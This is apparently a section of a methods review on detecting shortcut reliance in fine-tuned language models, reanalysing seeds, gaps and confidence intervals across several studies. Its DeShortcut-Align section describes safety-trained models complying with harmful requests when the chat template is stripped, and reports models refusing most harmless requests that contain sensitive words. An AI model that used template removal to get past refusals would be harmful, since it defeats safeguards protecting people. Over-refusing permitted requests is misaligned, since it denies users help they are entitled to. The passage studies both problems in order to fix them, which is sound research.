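A model could also represent the difference between aligned and conflicting items and still give both the same label. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for this in BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), fine-tuning each on MNLI five times. The encoder (everything below the output layer) summarises each sentence pair. The output layer divides the space of possible summaries into one region per label. Most HANS items fell in the entailment region whatever their correct label, but the aligned and conflicting items were largely separate within it.

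Delbari and Pilehvar measured this separation by freezing each encoder and training a new linear classifier on its summaries of HANS items, using the correct labels. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original output layer, aligned | Original output layer, conflicting | New linear classifier, all of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 9.6 | 91.1 |
| BERT | 97.7 | 32.4 | 95.6 |
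| RoBERTa | 98.7 | 50.1 | 95.4 |

With shuffled labels, the new classifier reached only about 56%. The seed barely affected the new classifier's score. Two BERT runs scored 52.8% and 67.6% on HANS as a whole, but the new classifier scored 95.0% and 95.5% on their summaries. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder learns much the same thing with every seed, while the randomly initialised output layer ends up with different decision boundaries.

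If they are right, a large gap shows how a model answers but not that the model lacks the information to answer correctly. This distinction is useful, but their evidence for it has a weakness. Each HANS template has only one correct label, so the new classifier could score well by recognising templates, for instance from a passive verb or the word "if", without judging whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Shuffling the labels cannot rule this out, because it also breaks the link between template and label. A better test would train the classifier on some templates and evaluate it on others.

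Delbari and Pilehvar give a case where separation fails. For BERT fine-tuned on the paraphrase task QQP, a new linear classifier scored only 61.4% on PAWS, compared with 57.2% for shuffled labels. They take this as a sign that good separation is not automatic, but the result fits the template explanation just as well, because PAWS does not consist of a few templates with fixed labels. They also did not test the output layer on its own, which they could have done by freezing one encoder and retraining only the output layer on MNLI with several seeds.

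A model with a misplaced decision boundary still answers "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats the premise's words, which is a problem for anyone about to use it. But adjusting the output layer might be enough to fix it.

### Matched item pairs

The most direct way to remove a difference in difficulty is to use the same items in both conditions and change only the shortcut. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) did this with solutions to mathematics problems in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They fine-tuned six models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, to judge whether a solution was correct. After each solution, the user said in one sentence that it was correct, that it was incorrect or that they were unsure. In the training data, the user called 95% of incorrect solutions incorrect, but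 only 5% of correct ones.

Matton and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC averaged 0.961 over the six models when the opinions in the test followed the training pattern, and fell to 0.062 when the researchers reversed the pattern. Both tests used the same 2,600 solutions, so difficulty cannot explain the drop. A general preference for one label cannot explain it either, because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the solutions, not on the cutoff between labels.

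Swapping one sentence for another is an exact edit, but changing most shortcuts requires rewriting the text. In a second task, the models judged from a short biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the shortcut. Matton and colleagues used one language model, Claude Opus, to change the person's gender and another, Claude Sonnet, to check that nothing else had changed, and discarded rewrites that failed the checks. Word overlap is even harder to edit because changing the words of a hypothesis often changes the correct label.

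### Models fine-tuned on balanced data

The performance gap of a model fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut does not predict the label indicates how large a gap to expect from other causes. Matton and colleagues trained such reference models for the mathematics task. The models' AUROC was 0.707 with the original pattern of opinions and 0.688 with the reversed one. This gap of about 0.02 is much smaller than the 0.90 gap for models trained with the shortcut, so the training data must be responsible for nearly all of the larger gap.

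Delbari and Pilehvar balanced MNLI in a similar way. They sorted its pairs into 100 bins by word overlap and drew equal numbers of pairs with each of the three labels from every bin. They then fine-tuned BERT with five seeds. The table gives HANS accuracy in percent, with what appear to be standard deviations in brackets, and the gap in percentage points.

| Training data | Aligned | Conflicting | Average | Gap |
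|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MNLI | 97.7 (1.2) | 32.4 (5.5) | 65.0 (2.6) | 65.3 |
| Balanced MNLI | 79.1 (3.5) | 48.8 (3.4) | 63.9 (1.2) | 30.3 |

Looking at the average, which did not improve, the researchers argue that word overlap in the training data is not the main cause of the failures. The gap suggests otherwise, since it more than halved. The SD of the gap is not in the paper, but it follows from the three SDs that are:

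Var(A − C) = 2 × [Var(A) + Var(C)] − Var(A + C)

The sum A + C is twice the average, so its variance is four times the variance of the average. This gives the gap an SD of about 6.0 points for full MNLI and 6.5 for balanced MNLI. The gap fell by 35 points, and with these SDs the 95% interval for the drop is about 26 to 44 points.

Balancing made BERT follow word overlap much less, but no better at telling the two conditions apart. Accuracy rose 16 points on conflicting items and fell 19 points on aligned ones. Across the balanced runs, the correlation between the two accuracies works out at about −0.8, so these runs differed mainly in how readily they answered "entailment". A smaller gap is good evidence of better inference only if the average of the two accuracies also rises.

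About 30 points of the gap remained after balancing. Unequal label frequencies in the fine-tuning data can't explain this remainder, so it must come from something else, such as pretraining, item difficulty or a label preference. The balanced set was also smaller, with 235,000 pairs instead of 392,000, so a random MNLI subset of the same size would have been a fairer comparison.

### Varying the strength of the shortcut

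If a shortcut causes the gap, the gap should widen when the shortcut is more reliable in the training data. Matton and colleagues tested three levels of reliability. The table gives AUROC on test items with the shortcut reversed, averaged over the six models. At 50%, the shortcut carries no information about the label.

| Task | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions | 0.706 | 0.380 | 0.062 |
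| Attorney or paralegal | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.271 |

The steady decline is hard to explain without the shortcut. Singh found the same with Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B on film reviews, with negative reviews in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training reviews followed this rule, Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews dropped from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%.

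Some shortcuts have much less effect. In another of Singh's experiments, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Gemma still scored 84.2% on ordinary reviews when 99% of the training reviews had such a label, even though a linear classifier could identify the speaker almost perfectly from the model's internal activations. Being able to decode a cue from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that its answers depend on that cue.

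In designs like these, the evaluator has to know which shortcut strength means "no shortcut". Singh reports that at a shortcut ratio of 0% on MNLI, Llama scored 17.1 points lower on pairs that fit the overlap rule than on a balanced set, and attributes this to the balanced set being easier. But a ratio of 0% seems to mean that every training pair broke the rule, in which case the neutral point would be 50%. A model trained at 0% could then learn the opposite rule, that high overlap means non-entailment, which would also produce a negative gap.

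The amount of training data should also stay fixed. With 99% of reviews following the capital-letter rule, Llama scored 49.0% on ordinary reviews in one of Singh's experiments and 69.6% in another. The main difference seems to be that the first used 2,000 training examples and the second 10,000, so the model would have had about 20 exceptions to learn from in the first and 100 in the second.

### How many seeds these controls used

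Matton and colleagues trained each model with one seed per setting, and their confidence intervals account only for the sampling of test items. Singh's main results also come from one seed.

The main effects probably still hold. A fall in AUROC from 0.961 to 0.062, averaged over six models, is far too large for an unlucky seed to explain. Smaller differences are less certain. As a remedy, Matton and colleagues propose showing the model every version of an item, one for each value of the shortcut, and averaging the predictions. On the biographies, with models trained only on the label, this gave AUROCs of 0.951, 0.886 and 0.945 at the three shortcut strengths. The strength of the shortcut doesn't explain the dip at the middle value, which may be chance variation between single runs.

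Singh's training penalty raised accuracy on shortcut-free or balanced items by exactly 10.0 points in each of the four settings where it helped. Four separate pairs of training runs would normally give four different gains, so the result needs repeating with new seeds.

An evaluator limited to 30 runs could train ten seeds at each of three shortcut strengths. The matched items would remove differences in difficulty, the 50% setting would give the baseline gap, and the ten seeds would show whether the gap widens consistently.

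### When out-of-distribution scores track shortcut reliance

Judging a model by its accuracy on data from another source would take less work than running the controls, but *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* shows that this works with only some datasets. The researchers ranked question-answering models trained on SQuAD by their accuracy on several test sets and by their reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those that a shortcut can solve and those that it cannot, then calculated the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups.

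The table shows how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's τ. τ is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

| Test set | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut reliance (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Three of the five out-of-distribution sets ranked models slightly better than SQuAD's own validation set did, and two ranked them far worse. Even a high τ can mislead, because the rankings agreed more about the weakest models than about the best. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could increase shortcut reliance by 23% on average.

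One reason is that datasets share shortcuts. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset in turn and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. The relative drop in accuracy was about 3% after training on SQuAD, 15% after TriviaQA and 16% after SearchQA. If the same shortcut works in the new dataset, a model that uses it can score well there. But shared shortcuts do not explain the whole pattern, since TriviaQA was the best dataset for detecting reliance and one of the worst for training. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions affects the scores.

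The rankings compare individual trained models, so retraining could swap the ranks of models with similar scores and change τ somewhat. But the difference between 0.81 and 0.09 is still large enough to matter. Without evidence that a dataset tracks a particular shortcut, a model's out-of-distribution score on it does not show whether the model relies on that shortcut.

### The difference between two gaps

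To claim that a new method reduces reliance, an evaluator has to compare two gaps:

reduction = (A − C under the old method) − (A − C under the new method)

Both methods are tested on the same items, so any difference in difficulty between aligned and conflicting items mostly cancels in the comparison. A label preference does not cancel if the new method changes it, so the report should also state how much of the reduction in the gap comes from higher accuracy on conflicting items and how much from lower accuracy on aligned items.

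If the runs of the two methods are independent, the standard error of the reduction is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the SDs of the gaps under each method and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. If the runs come in pairs, the evaluator calculates one reduction per pair and divides the SD of those reductions by the square root of the number of pairs.

Pairing a run of one method with a run of the other makes sense only if the two runs share a real source of variation. They do if both start from the same pretrained model in an experiment that uses several, or if the seed gives both the same starting weights and data order. Sharing a seed number is not enough, because the same number produces a different data order if one method trains on more examples. Pairing such runs gains nothing and leaves fewer degrees of freedom, which widens the interval when there are few runs.

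### DeShortcut-Align and template sensitivity

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of shortcuts to safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. A chat model normally receives each request inside a template of fixed text and markers. They found that safety-trained models complied with the same harmful requests more often when the template was missing. Safety training had apparently made the models' refusals depend partly on the template.

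Template sensitivity is the percentage of harmful requests that a model resists with the template minus the percentage it resists without it, averaged over three test sets. It resembles a gap, except that removing the template makes the shortcut unavailable instead of misleading. To reduce template sensitivity, DeShortcut-Align also trains the model to give the safe answer while its attention to the template is blocked. A second part of the method adds harmless requests that contain words typical of harmful ones.

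The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with three seeds per method and report that template sensitivity fell from 23.80 ± 2.36 to 11.92 ± 1.04 percentage points. The results for each seed show what the ± means.

| Seed | Ordinary fine-tuning | DeShortcut-Align | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.98 | 12.89 | 12.09 |
| 1 | 25.33 | 10.83 | 14.50 |
| 2 | 21.10 | 12.05 | 9.05 |
| Mean | 23.80 | 11.92 | 11.88 |

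These figures give SDs of 2.35 and 1.04, and standard errors of 1.36 and 0.60. The ± is therefore the SD, apart from a small rounding difference.

The runs should count as unpaired. Every run starts from the same released model, so the seed mainly determines the data order. DeShortcut-Align adds 627 harmless requests to the 1,000 harmful ones, which changes that order even when the seed number is the same. The standard error of the reduction is √(2.35²/3 + 1.04²/3), or 1.48 points. Welch's t-interval, which allows the two methods to have different SDs, uses a multiplier of about 3.35, giving a 95% interval of about 7 to 17 points. Pairing by seed number would widen it to about 5 to 19.

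This is good evidence for a reduction in this model, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. With three runs per method, the interval depends on assuming normality, and a test that shuffles the method labels cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10. However, on each of the three test sets, the largest gap under DeShortcut-Align was smaller than the smallest gap under ordinary fine-tuning.

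The gap shrank because the models resisted more harmful requests without the template, up from 61.5% to 73.3%. With the template, they resisted about 85% under both methods. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 34.1% to 27.9%, so the models were not simply refusing more of everything. Some template sensitivity remains, but Qwen3-1.7B already had 6.3 points of it before any safety training.

Other results in the paper need more caution. The largest reduction, 72%, is for a model with 7 billion parameters and compares only one result per method, whereas the reduction measured across three seeds is 50%. For Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning, template sensitivity fell only from 15.8 to 12.9 points. If this model's runs vary as much as the smaller model's, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so a fall of 2.9 points could easily be chance.

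More seeds would not correct grading errors. An automatic grader, Llama Guard, decided whether each answer was safe. On 150 sampled items, its ratings matched human judgement 98.7% of the time for DeShortcut-Align's answers, but only 77.3% of the time for the untrained model's. It rated 54% of the untrained model's answers safe, while human experts rated 65% safe. If it also marks too many safe answers as unsafe when they are given without the template, every measured gap is too large.

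Liu and colleagues tested the effect of sensitive words separately, using 150 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that reused their vocabulary. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning resisted 98.7% of the harmful requests but also failed to help fully with 94.7% of the harmless ones. With DeShortcut-Align, these figures were 98.0% and 32.7%. The 62-point fall is impressive, but the researchers wrote the harmless requests with the same procedure that produced the method's extra training data, which may favour the method. The test also included no harmless requests without the sensitive words, so readers cannot tell whether the ordinary model reacted to those words or refused almost everything.

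### Invariant risk minimization across five seeds

Dranker and colleagues studied a method whose results varied much more. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) divides the training data into groups in which the shortcut is reliable to different degrees, here 70% and 90%. It then minimises

Σ [loss in the group + λ × (gradient in the group)²]

where the sum covers the groups. The gradient measures how much the loss in a group would change if all the model's outputs became slightly more or less confident. A model that relies on the shortcut should be more confident in the 90% group than in the 70% group. No single level of confidence suits both, so the penalty stays above zero. A feature that is equally reliable in both groups avoids this problem. The setting λ controls how much the penalty counts, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

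IRM's advantage shrank as the data became more realistic. On an artificial task with one-letter sentences, the model with ordinary training scored 0% once the shortcut was reversed, and the model trained with IRM scored 100%. Dranker and colleagues then added artificial marker words to SNLI and fine-tuned BERT. On items with misleading markers, the model with ordinary training scored 79.2% and the IRM model 83.5%, compared with 88.9% for a model trained without markers.

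The results were even closer with natural shortcuts. The table gives means over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. Scores are percent accuracy for the hypothesis-wording shortcut in SNLI and F1 times 100 for the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI.

| Shortcut and method | Aligned | Conflicting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis wording, ordinary training | 97.4 (0.3) | 62.6 (1.2) | 34.8 |
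| Hypothesis wording, IRM | 91.4 (2.9) | 65.1 (2.3) | 26.3 |
| Word overlap, ordinary training | 96.7 (0.3) | 62.7 (2.0) | 34.0 |
| Word overlap, IRM | 95.4 (1.1) | 64.1 (3.9) | 31.3 |

On conflicting items, IRM's SD was about twice that of ordinary training. The paper gives no SD for the gap, but the SDs of the two conditions limit how large it can be. For hypothesis wording, IRM reduced the gap by 8.5 points. Even with the largest possible gap SDs, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 2 to 15 points if the runs are independent, so the reduction is probably real. But 6.0 of the 8.5 points came from lower accuracy on aligned items, which users of such a method don't want.

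For word overlap, the reduction was only 2.7 points. The interval runs from about −1 to 6 points with the smallest possible SDs, and from about −3 to 9 with the largest. Both intervals include zero, so the results from five seeds do not establish that IRM reduced this gap. Because both methods train on the same data, pairing their scores by seed would be reasonable if they used the same seeds. Pairing might narrow the interval, but it would require the scores for each seed.

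The overlap results also looked worse when broken down by type of pair. IRM's gain came from entailment pairs with little overlap. On non-entailment pairs with high overlap, the kind that HANS contains, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and it also did worse on HANS itself.

In further experiments with less training data, some IRM runs collapsed and scored near chance even on their own training data. Dranker and colleagues kept these runs in their results. A collapsed model's gap is close to zero, so a few such runs can make a method appear to remove the shortcut. An evaluator can identify collapsed runs from ordinary validation accuracy and report the mean gap with and without them.
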